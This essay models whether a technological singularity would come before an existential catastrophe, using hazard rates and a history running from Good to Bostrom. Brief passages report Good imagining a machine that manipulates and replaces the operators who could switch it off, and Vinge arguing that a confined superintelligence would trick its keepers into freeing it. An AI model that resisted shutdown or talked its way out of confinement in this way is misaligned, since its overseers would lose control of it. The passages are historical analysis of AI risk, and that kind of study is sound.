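# Will the Technological Singularity Come Before a Catastrophe? The Timing Argument and Its Assumptions

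## What it means for one event to come before the other

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines become able to improve their own intelligence and soon far exceed the intelligence of people. An existential catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered disease that kills everyone, would leave nobody to build the machines, so if it comes first, the singularity never will. Nobody knows when either event will happen, or whether it will. Some writers conclude that research should hurry, and the statistician I. J. Good claimed in 1965 that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Others answer that research is so slow that some disaster will end it. Both are claims about relative timing, and settling them requires knowing how soon the machines may come and how dangerous the wait for them is.

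The race between the singularity and a catastrophe depends only on which happens first, so it would exist even if one laboratory did all the world's research. The term "AI race," in contrast, usually means a contest between companies or countries to build something before a rival does. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* discusses that kind of contest.

### The singularity as an intelligence explosion

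The narrow meaning of "singularity" rests on an argument by Good. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity will surpass them at designing machines. It can therefore design a machine better than any that people could design, including itself. Its successor can do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reserves the word "singularity" for this process, in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. He places superintelligence at the far end of the process and suggests that it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

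Chalmers also describes a stricter use of "singularity," in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Suppose that designers who are themselves computer programs take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. The next doubling takes them one year and the one after that six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never exceeds four, infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules this out, but he thinks the human brain is probably nowhere near the physical limits. The timing question requires only that machines end up far beyond people.

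The loose use of "singularity" causes more confusion. Many people use the word to mean that technology changes ever faster, with consequences nobody can foresee. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, called this idea "accelerating change" and separated it from the intelligence explosion. Its strong form holds that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so a forecaster can work out fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky pointed out that this conflicts with the strong form of the intelligence explosion, because anyone who extends the present hardware trend to 2099 assumes that the smarter-than-human machines built along the way will do nothing to speed it up.

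Defining the singularity as accelerating change also leaves no distinct moment that could come before or after a war, because a smooth exponential curve has the same shape at every point. An intelligence explosion, by contrast, would start when machines take over the work of designing better machines.

The singularity may also take some time from start to finish. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the research group Forethought distinguishes an explosion driven by software improvements alone from one that also needs better chip technology, and from a "full-stack" explosion that needs more chip production as well. Software has the shortest delays because each new round only requires training new models, while chip production has the longest because it requires building factories. A software explosion might finish before anything could interrupt it, but a full-stack explosion could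 take years, and a war might stop it halfway. If it does take years, "the date of the singularity" refers to a period rather than a single date.

### Which catastrophes count

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Most later writers start from this definition. The test is whether humanity can recover. Bostrom classes moderate global warming and a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, though he adds that endurable does not mean acceptable. An existential catastrophe is the event itself rather than the risk of it.

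The timing argument concerns existential catastrophes that would stop AI research. Extinction is the clearest example. A collapse from which civilization never recovers would also end the research, even if people survived for a very long time. Some other existential catastrophes would not. Bostrom's definition includes a permanent, repressive world regime, which a small group might set up because it controlled the first superintelligence. Such a regime would come after the singularity, so it could not prevent it.

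### Hazard rates

Neither event has a known date, so the usual way to describe each is by its hazard rate, the probability per year that it happens given that it has not happened yet. The idea comes from insurance and engineering. *Assessing Product Reliability*, from the US standards institute NIST, compares a hazard rate to a car's speedometer reading, which gives the speed at this instant and may be different at the next. For example, *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) argues from the 200,000 years *Homo sapiens* has lasted that natural causes almost certainly have less than a one in 14,000 chance of ending the species in any given year.

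Hazards add up over time, but the resulting probability is always smaller than their sum. For example, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models an irreversible loss of human control over AI, a hazard of 0.01 a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. The probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent, where e is about 2.718. This is less than 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once, so each month's hazard applies only if it hasn't already happened.

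### The simplest model

Let s be the hazard rate of the singularity and c the hazard rate of a catastrophe that would prevent it. Assume that both rates stay constant and that the two events are independent, so that news about one carries no information about the other. The chance that the singularity comes first is then

s / (s + c).

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Competing Exponentials* (2013), a recitation from a probability course, shows why. Each event can be treated as the first arrival in its own random stream, and the two streams can be merged. If singularity arrivals have rate s and catastrophe arrivals have rate c, the merged stream has rate s + c, and the probability that its first arrival is the singularity is s/(s + c).

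If the singularity's rate s is 2 percent a year and the catastrophe's rate c is 0.1 percent a year, the singularity alone would take 50 years on average to occur, and the catastrophe alone would take 1,000. The chance that the singularity comes first is 2/2.1, or about 95 percent. If s equals c, the chance is 50 percent, whether both rates are 5 percent or 0.01 percent a year.

Because only the ratio of s to c matters, a sceptic has to show that research is slow compared with the danger. The common argument that we will not live to see the singularity because research is slow leaves out this comparison. If s is 0.1 percent a year, the average wait is a thousand years, but if c is 0.01 percent, the singularity still comes first with a probability of about 91 percent. Separate dangers strengthen the sceptical case because their rates add up to c. If nuclear war and engineered disease each have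 a rate of 0.1 percent, c is 0.2 percent, and every further danger raises it.

Many arguments take a different form and start from a forecast: the singularity will arrive in T years unless something stops it. What matters then is the chance that humanity gets through those T years, which is

e^(−cT).

If c is 0.2 percent a year and T is 20 years, the exponent is −0.04 and the chance is 96 percent. If T is 200 years instead, the exponent is −0.4 and the chance drops to 67 percent. Many advocates of the singularity expect a wait of decades, roughly as in the first case, while Chalmers allows centuries for human-level AI, roughly as in the second. The table gives a few more values.

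| Yearly hazard of catastrophe (c) | Arrival in 20 years | Arrival in 50 years | Arrival in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 82% |
| 0.2% | 96% | 90% | 67% |
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 14% |

The formula also shows how large the danger must be for a catastrophe to be more likely to come first. If the singularity is 20 years away, c must exceed about 3.5 percent a year, but if it is 200 years away, 0.35 percent is enough. Someone who expects the singularity within a generation, and a catastrophe before it, must therefore think the danger is very high, while someone who expects the singularity to take centuries can reach the same conclusion with a much lower estimate.

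Averaging e^(−cT) over all the arrival dates that a constant rate s allows gives s/(s + c), but the two formulas can give different probabilities for the same average wait. Suppose c is 2 percent a year. Humanity has a 37 percent chance of reaching the singularity if its date is fixed at exactly 50 years from now, but a 50 percent chance if 50 years is the average wait under a constant rate. The chance is higher when the date is uncertain because very early arrivals raise it more than very late ones lower it. A forecaster who gives only a single year will therefore tend to understate the chance that the singularity comes first.

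### What the model leaves out

The textbook chapter *Exponential Distributions* explains that under a constant hazard rate, the time already spent waiting has no effect on how much longer the wait will be. Statisticians call this property memorylessness. It describes asteroid strikes fairly well but research poorly, because each decade of research builds on the one before, and fifty years of work ought to make success in the following year more likely. The model also makes the singularity certain to arrive eventually if nothing interrupts it, when in fact it may never arrive. Bostrom lists "technological arrest" among his scenarios, a future in which the technical difficulties prove too great for anyone to overcome.

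The danger changes too. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a "peril rate", an extra yearly risk of death that applies only during a "time of perils", and estimates it from forecasts of major pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100. According to IEEE's *Hazard Function*, the chance of survival to a given date is e^(−H), where H is the hazard accumulated by that date, however it rose or fell. If the danger is 0.5 percent a year for the next 20 years and 0.1 percent a year afterwards, the chance of surviving the first 20 years is about 90 percent, and the chance of surviving 200 years is about 76 percent. Compared with a steady 0.2 percent a year, these odds are worse for an early singularity and better for a late one. The average danger over a century is therefore not enough to estimate which event will come first, because the answer also depends on how the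 danger changes during the century.

The assumption of independence is harder to repair. Bostrom judged that the greatest existential risks of the next couple of centuries come from the activities of advanced technological civilization itself. If he is right, the same scientific progress that brings the singularity closer may also bring new weapons closer. If progress doubles both rates, the ratio s/(s + c) stays the same, and whichever event comes first comes sooner. Faster progress makes the singularity more likely to come first only if some of the danger does not grow with technology. For example, if s is 2 percent and c consists of 0.5 percent from new technology and 0.5 percent from everything else, the singularity comes first with a probability of 67 percent. Doubling the pace of all technology raises this to 73 percent, but no pace can raise it above 80 percent, because the danger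 from new technology grows at the same rate as s.

Humanity may recover from some catastrophes, which complicates the use of hazard rates. According to NIST's handbook, these rates strictly apply only to things that cannot be repaired, because they describe the time to a first and final failure. Chalmers mentions a nuclear war that sets back technological capacity enormously, which would delay the singularity without preventing it. Suppose that s equals c, but that society recovers from nine in ten of the catastrophes counted in c and resumes research at the old pace. Only the remaining tenth can rule out the singularity, so the chance that it comes first rises from 50 to about 91 percent. This estimate is optimistic, since recovery may be harder than it assumes. Bostrom doubted that a collapsed civilization would be certain to rise again, because the present one may have used up the most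 accessible coal, oil and minerals, although he thought that surviving records of its technology would help. A damaged society might also face higher risks while it rebuilds.

The model's last omission is that the singularity could itself cause a catastrophe. Bostrom's list of ways for humanity to die includes a badly programmed superintelligence, which might be told to solve a mathematical problem and turn the whole solar system into a calculating device. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) splits the risk from superintelligence in this century into two factors: how likely people are to create it, and how likely a catastrophe is to follow if they do. Call the second probability q. It is a transition risk, which humanity faces once, when superintelligence arrives, and which does not build up with each year of waiting. The chance of reaching the singularity and surviving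 it is then the earlier result multiplied by 1 − q. In the example with s at 2 percent and c at 0.1 percent, a q of 10 percent lowers the figure from 95 to 86 percent. The chance that another catastrophe comes first is a little under 5 percent in that example, so if q is above 5 percent, superintelligence is a greater danger than all the catastrophes that might come before it.

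## 1959 to 1993: the claim that survival depends on building the machine early

When Good first described an intelligence explosion, he saw the machine itself as the danger. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), an IBM research report, he wrote that the "explosion" would lead either to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. Six years later he claimed that people would not survive unless they built such a machine early. Both statements can be true, since building a dangerous machine may still be the only way to survive. But the later claim assumes a second danger that the machine would remove, and Good said very little about what it was.

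### What Good argued in 1962 and 1965

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined building up to the explosion in steps. If engineers could make a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and the baby Newton for a little more. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. After that, science would advance far faster than ever before. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He admitted that machines might never match gifted people, but thought it "odds on" that they could. If they couldn't, he saw specially bred human geniuses as the main hope for explosive progress.

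Good made no claim about survival in his 1962 essay. He expected the machines to bring great advances in medicine, and most of the problems he raised were side effects of their success, such as overpopulation once disease had been eliminated. He also worried that rival machines might come into conflict, so he wanted there eventually to be only one, controlled by the United Nations. He suggested that an American and a Russian machine might agree to merge.

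I. J. Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good then turns immediately to the study of the brain. He gives no argument for the claim in his introduction, and he names no particular danger there, in his discussion of the machine's value, or in his conclusions. He comes closest when he remarks that the machines will create social problems but might also solve them, along with the problems created by "microbes and men", a phrase that could cover disease, war and almost anything else.

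In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book about AI, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat writes that Good had in mind problems such as the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. The list is Barrat's own, but it is plausible because Good based the paper partly on a talk he gave in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and later described the opening sentence as his words during the Cold War.

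Good tried to estimate the monetary value of survival. An earlier writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anyone would provide more than about a thousandth of a keynes, or 100 million pounds, to build it. On these figures, spending that amount is worthwhile if it has more than a one in a billion chance of producing the machine.

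However, Good also conceded that the machine's value might be negative, because it might make the human race redundant. This undermines the calculation, because if a bad outcome would do as much harm as a good outcome would do good, the project is worth funding only if the good outcome is more likely, however little the project costs.

### Why survival might require a machine, and why early

Others later supplied some of the missing argument. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas compiled by the Less Wrong user lukeprog, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who asked in 1988 why anyone should rush to build machines that threaten our existence. He answered that our culture has very little choice if it is to remain viable, because sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve, a large asteroid will hit the earth, or the sun will expand. He reasoned that a bigger and more competent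 culture can cope with bigger disasters, which are rarer, so a culture that grows fast enough has some chance of surviving forever.

If the yearly hazard is a constant c, however small, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−cT), which falls towards zero as T grows. Indefinite survival, and therefore this argument, requires the hazard to keep falling fast enough for its total to stay finite. Suppose the hazard is 0.2 percent a year for the first century and then halves every century. The total is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 and so on, which never exceeds 0.4, so the chance of surviving forever is e^(−0.4), or about 67 percent. A machine that removed one danger after another might produce a decline like this.

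That is a reason to build the machine eventually, but Good claimed that people had to build it early. How early depends on how large the hazard is now. Moravec's examples are mostly natural dangers, which are small from year to year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated an upper limit of one in 14,000 a year for the risk of extinction from natural causes. At that rate, a delay of fifty years adds less than 0.4 percentage points to the risk.

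Good's claim depends on a much larger danger. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which was up to 35 years away. A risk of about 2 percent a year would have given humanity only an even chance of lasting that long. In the 1960s that was a defensible estimate of the risk of nuclear war, but it is much harder to defend for a war that nobody survives.

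By 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz had stated the claim more weakly. The timeline quotes him as writing that survival "may" depend on building such a machine early, or that the machine may instead take over and make the human race redundant.

### The docile machine

In his most famous sentence, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided the machine is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Barrat points out that writers who quote the sentence often drop this condition. The condition is circular, because people could trust the machine's advice on how to control it only if it were already under control.

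Good returned to the difficulty for years, as passages collected by lukeprog show. In 1970 he responded to the suggestion that operators should stand ready to switch off the power by arguing that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people would have to watch its motivation, as they do with politicians. He proposed an association to study the problem and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. In 1982 he noted that philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to settle questions that the designer of an ethical machine might need to answer. He would not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it, which brings back the same circularity.

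In 1998 Good changed his mind about the opening sentence. The IEEE Computer Society had given him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, in which he wrote, in the third person, that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He thought international competition kept people from preventing the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, but Barrat obtained a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant, and quotes from it.

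Good had come to see a greater transition risk from the machine itself, though he had not decided that war or disease was less dangerous. If the transition risk is close to certainty, building the machine early only brings extinction forward. In 1962 he had hoped that the United Nations would control a single machine, but by 1998 he evidently expected rivalry between countries to rule that out. He stated his suspicion in a short biographical note and offered no estimate of the risk, so the note is better evidence of his beliefs than of the actual danger.

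### A population curve that reaches infinity

Good's dates were guesses, but other writers have tried to extrapolate the date from a growth curve. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, predicted in *Science* that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, though this had nothing to do with intelligent machines.

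They began from an observation about cooperation. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so their numbers level off as the bottle fills. People can communicate and work together, so a larger population may be better at overcoming its environment and may grow faster as a result. Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that this curve fitted them well:

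N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

Here N is the number of people and t is the date. The best fit gave K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87. At the start of 2026 the denominator is 0.87^0.99, or about 0.871, so the formula gives 179 billion / 0.871, or about 205 billion people. The real number is about 8.3 billion, according to the Slovenian news report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*.

The curve reaches infinity because its doublings speed up. Since k is almost exactly 1, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. In 1960, 67 years remained, so the next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after that 17, and the one after that 8. Infinitely many doublings fit in before the end of 2026, just as they fit into four years in Chalmers's example of computers that design faster computers. An exponential curve, by contrast, has a constant doubling time, so it grows without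 limit but has a finite value on every date.

The exact day was partly a joke. The date t₀ fell 0.87 of the way through 2026, which is 13 November, but it had a margin of error of five and a half years. That day would also have been von Foerster's 115th birthday, as the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung notes in *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. The data don't fix the year very firmly either. *End of the world in 2026?*, a page that lets readers refit the curve, reports that a date near 2100 with k at 1.17 also matches reasonably well.

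For several decades the population kept up with the curve. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, finds the population slightly ahead in 1994, halfway to the date, but IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it began falling behind in about 1993. The date has now passed and the forecast failed, as UA.News reports in *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster*.

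World population growth began to slow long before the 1990s. According to David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. On von Foerster's curve, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity, which was only about 1.7 percent in 1968. The real population was therefore still pulling ahead of the curve when its growth began to slow. By 1994 the curve required growth of 3 percent a year, and the population was no longer ahead. Anyone who only compared the population with the forecast would have noticed the slowdown some 25 years late.

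Von Foerster and his colleagues thought the outcome could be avoided. They wanted a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The global birth rate is now slightly below half that level, according to IBTimes UK, though no such mechanism exists. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in the Tiroler Tageszeitung, says the error was to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a timeless law. For most of history, more food and better tools meant more surviving children, and more people meant more inventions. But during the twentieth century, richer families in most of the world began to have fewer children.

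No population can be infinite, so t₀ is best read as the date by which the trend has to break. The curve cannot show whether the trend will break because people have fewer children or because more people die. The 1960 article predicts that the growing population will be "squeezed to death", so its singularity and its catastrophe are the same event.

### From population to economic output

Roodman applied the same idea to total world output, which he considers a better indicator of the capacity to innovate than population. His series runs from 10,000 BCE, when he estimates world output was $1.6 billion, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. A curve of von Foerster's type fits the series very well and reaches infinity in 2047.

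Because history includes plagues, wars and lucky inventions, Roodman built a version with random shocks and simulated it thousands of times. He hoped randomness would make an infinite future possible but avoidable. However, in simulations that began in 2019, practically every path eventually exploded, and the median year was again 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years either way. In simulations that began in 10,000 BCE, the median year was 1527, but some paths exploded as early as 3000 BCE and others had not exploded by 5000 CE.

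The confidence range assumes that the model has the right form, and Roodman found signs that it does not. He tested it by fitting it to the data before a given date and checking how surprising the next figure was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than the model predicted, and every figure since 1990 was lower. His colleague Tom Davidson offers an explanation in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. In the most plausible economic models, new ideas get harder to find, so growth accelerates only if extra output also leads to more people looking for them. That stopped happening when birth rates fell. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years.

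Machines that could do research would restore the link, because a richer economy could build more of them. This connects the growth curves to Good's argument, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion. But he does not treat 2047 as a forecast. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), shows that the infinities disappear once the model includes natural resources that growth can use up. Explosion can then lead to implosion. He concludes that the world economy tends towards instability over the long run and that the range of credible futures is wide. He mentions environmental collapse and an AI disaster as possible forms of implosion, and thinks a mixture of explosion and implosion is more likely than either alone.

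If he is right, the singularity and a catastrophe are not independent events, and a curve fitted to past output cannot be used to predict which would come first.

### Vinge's window

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's intelligence explosion with a date from a growth curve. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a NASA symposium, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had been promising this for the previous thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

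Vinge based the window largely on computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Ray Kurzweil later made this kind of extrapolation famous. Improvement at a steady rate is exponential and never becomes infinite, so a forecaster has to get a date by choosing a level that matters. Vinge chose the computing power of the human brain. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is almost the same as his own window.

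The predicted date therefore depends mostly on the estimate of the brain's power, and the experts disagreed about that estimate. One minority at the workshop believed that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, in which case the machines might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the first gap takes about 15 years to close and the second about 50, which puts parity at 2007 or 2042.

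Vinge also expected the software to involve many false starts, so that machines would become self-aware only after their hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. He described how the forecast might fail altogether. If the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most estimates, or if machines could not think at all, designers would be unable to automate their increasingly complex work, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s. The result would be a golden age of very powerful machines, but also an end to progress.

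When Vinge discussed whether the singularity could be avoided, he considered technical obstacles but not a war or a plague that stops the research first. He returned to the subject in a 2007 talk, which appears in his own list of essays as "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" In 1993 he was sure that laws could not stop the singularity, because each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country that banned it would only let another get there first.

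Vinge was much less hopeful than Good had been in 1965 about what would follow. He thought Good had understood the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, and that the machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He did not expect confinement to work, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would give them advice that seemed helpful but set it free. He also distrusted built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competition would favour the more dangerous versions. He listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible results, five years before Good reached a similar conclusion for a similar reason.

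## 1996 to 2008: superintelligence before nanotechnology and other new weapons

Good claimed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but he never said what would otherwise kill everyone. By the late 1990s some writers had an answer in molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building things atom by atom. They most feared a robot the size of a bacterium that could copy itself out of ordinary matter and soon number in the trillions. With a particular danger and a rough date for it, they turned Good's claim into an argument that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, which would offer little protection against a superintelligence.

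### Yudkowsky's deadline

Eliezer Yudkowsky urged people to reach the singularity quickly before he cited a danger as the reason. In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) told a mailing list about his new essay "Staring Into the Singularity", which offered readers an interim meaning of life, to get to the singularity as fast as possible. The announcement mentions no danger that would make speed necessary.

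Ten days later Yudkowsky worked out a date in a letter, *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (1996). He put the human brain at 10^17 operations a second and the computers of the day at 10^12, and assumed that computing power doubles every 18 months. Computers would then need about 17 doublings, or 25 years, to match the brain, which they would do in late 2021. After that the computers do the research themselves and each doubling takes less time than the last, so infinitely many fit into three years and the singularity arrives in about 2025. Yudkowsky told his correspondent that the era of merely human intelligence would be over before nanotechnology became familiar, so at this stage he saw no need to hurry superintelligence to get it first. He called his arithmetic "totally implausible". It was too optimistic because exponential growth eventually stops, as it does for bacteria in a dish,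 and too pessimistic because bacteria, unlike the computers, cannot think.

Two years later, in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that the world was unstable and would settle either into extinction, through nuclear or nanotechnological war, or into a singularity. He reasoned that some generation would have to face that choice and asked why anyone should put it off. One reason to wait would be that a later generation might have better odds.

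*The Plan to Singularity* (2000) set a deadline. Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if work on it continued at the current rate and no other technology arrived first and sped it up. He gave nanotechnology a 95 percent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012, and then moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier because of recent breakthroughs and investments. He put AI at 2020. If nobody intervened, nanotechnology would therefore arrive about ten years before AI, and he expected it to destroy the world. He predicted that powerful organizations would develop nanotechnological weapons as fast as they could, try to keep them from everyone else, and use them for blackmail or attack. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons lacked them. He admitted that he found it hard to picture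 the descent into chaos in detail.

His solution was a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and set off an intelligence explosion by redesigning itself. His target date was 2010, though he preferred 2005. He ruled out uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer, because he did not expect it until 2040 and saw no way to bring it forward by thirty years. He thought AI would be relatively easy to speed up.

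In the plan, Yudkowsky proposed choosing between actions by multiplying the probability of each possible future by its value and adding up the results. In his example, one action carries a 30 percent chance of nanotechnological war and a 50 percent chance of the singularity. For another action, the chances are 20 and 45 percent. He assigned no values, but if all other futures count as zero, the second action is better whenever the war is more than half as bad as the singularity is good. The example does not include a singularity that goes badly. Elsewhere in the plan he wrote that people could not afford to be "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get".

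Yudkowsky also prepared for nanotechnology to come first. He wanted designs for survival stations in space and a crude seed AI, worked out in advance, to run on the enormously powerful computers nanotechnology would make possible. He considered the seed AI the most effective strategy for that case. If it worked, AI would quickly follow nanotechnology, which would shorten the interval people had to survive between the two.

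### Joy's proposal to give the technologies up

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had a similar fear but drew a very different conclusion. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The Register (2000) reported that his main concern was destructive self-replication, which he thought more dangerous than twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction. According to a news story reposted by IATP, an agricultural policy institute, he feared that individuals or small groups could now cause accidents and abuses.

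Joy wanted people to relinquish the most dangerous lines of research. His list included robotics as well as the weapons, so relinquishing them all would end the race between them. In his reply that October, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

Bostrom gave more detailed reasons for doubting bans. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes or large plants that inspectors can find, but nanotechnology might need neither. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a few violations do little harm, but a single self-replicating robot that escaped could be fatal. He also counted a permanent end to technological progress as an existential catastrophe, so in his view giving up these technologies for good would be one too.

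### The argument in steps

Bostrom thought that people could do little to prevent a commercially valuable technology from appearing but had some influence over when it appeared. He therefore proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He called this "differential technological development". In biology, it means promoting vaccines, drugs, protective equipment and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it means deploying defences before many independent powers can use the technology to attack. Bostrom considered an advance that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes it.

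He then applied the idea to superintelligence. His argument has four steps:

1. Superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology will both arrive at some point, so people will have to face the dangers of each.
2. A superintelligence would reduce the danger from nanotechnology.
3. Nanotechnology would do little to reduce the danger from superintelligence.
4. It is therefore safer for superintelligence to arrive first.

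The second step depends on timing. Bostrom expected a destructive nanobot to be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, leaving a period of vulnerability between the two. A superintelligence would speed up all work on nanotechnology, including the dangerous work, but it would shorten that period. If the risk of catastrophe during the period were 3 percent a year, the total risk would be about 26 percent if the defence took ten years to build, and 3 percent if a superintelligence could build it in one.

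The whole argument fits into one comparison. Let q again be the probability of catastrophe when superintelligence arrives, and n the probability that nanotechnology causes one when there is no superintelligence to help. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both dangers without help, and its chance is

(1 − n)(1 − q).

If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger completely, the chance of survival is 1 − q. With n at 30 percent and q at 20 percent, the chance is 56 percent if the other danger comes first and 80 percent if superintelligence does. Superintelligence first is the better order however large q is, because the factor 1 − q applies in both orders. This explains how Bostrom could rank badly programmed superintelligence among the more likely causes of human extinction and still want superintelligence early.

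He allowed one main exception. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so someone who thinks it is important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds might want nanotechnology first. In that case q depends on the order, so it no longer cancels out.

Bostrom returned to the argument in "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003), where he concluded that building superintelligence as soon as possible, but with great care, would minimize the overall risk. Speed and care can conflict. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he again preferred that superintelligence come before the other dangerous technologies, but weighed this against the main benefit of a later arrival, which is more time to learn how to control it.

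### What the argument needs

Wanting superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology is a reason to hurry only if nanotechnology is close. If nanotechnology is a century further away than superintelligence, superintelligence will come first anyway. If nanotechnology is impossible, the order makes no difference. Yudkowsky's case for haste therefore relied on the ten-year gap between his two dates, both of which he described as best guesses.

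The argument also requires that working faster can change the outcome. Yudkowsky did not think a private team would be fast enough, so he wanted to create an AI industry that was built around shared, open-source software and would grow as fast as the early web. He guessed that about $100,000 would get the work started. By the time he last revised the plan, in April 2001, he had added a note calling much of it obsolete. His Singularity Institute, founded in July 2000, intended to build the seed AI with a private research team because he now thought the job might take fewer resources.

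The most doubtful condition is that hurrying leaves q unchanged. In the example above, if haste is certain to reverse the order, it is worthwhile as long as it raises q from 20 percent to no more than 44 percent, since 1 − 0.44 equals the 56 percent chance of surviving in the worse order. If haste has only a one in ten chance of making superintelligence arrive first, the chance of survival is (1 − q) × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7), or 0.73 × (1 − q), and haste does more harm than good once it raises q above about 23 percent. A small team that tries to bring the date forward by ten or fifteen years is probably closer to this second case.

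Slowing nanotechnology would also let superintelligence arrive first, without rushing the AI, and Bostrom's principle includes that option. It is harder to do, because a project can speed up its own work without permission but needs every other capable group to cooperate to slow a technology. Yudkowsky made it a rule to assume that in any large group, at least one person will take the action everyone else is worried about.

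### Vinge on a future without the singularity

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vernor Vinge (2007) still regarded the singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future, but he asked what would follow if it never came. He called the opening period of this scenario the "Age of Failed Dreams". In this scenario, programmers never learn to exploit increasingly powerful hardware, large automation projects fail spectacularly, and demand for better chips falls. Manufacturers slow down, Moore's Law fails even though no physical barrier is in sight, and by 2040 old people in retirement homes are asking where the singularity is.

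In this future, nanotechnological assemblers also fail to appear, because they would depend on something like AI. If Vinge was right about that dependence, nanotechnology could not have arrived before AI in the race Yudkowsky described.

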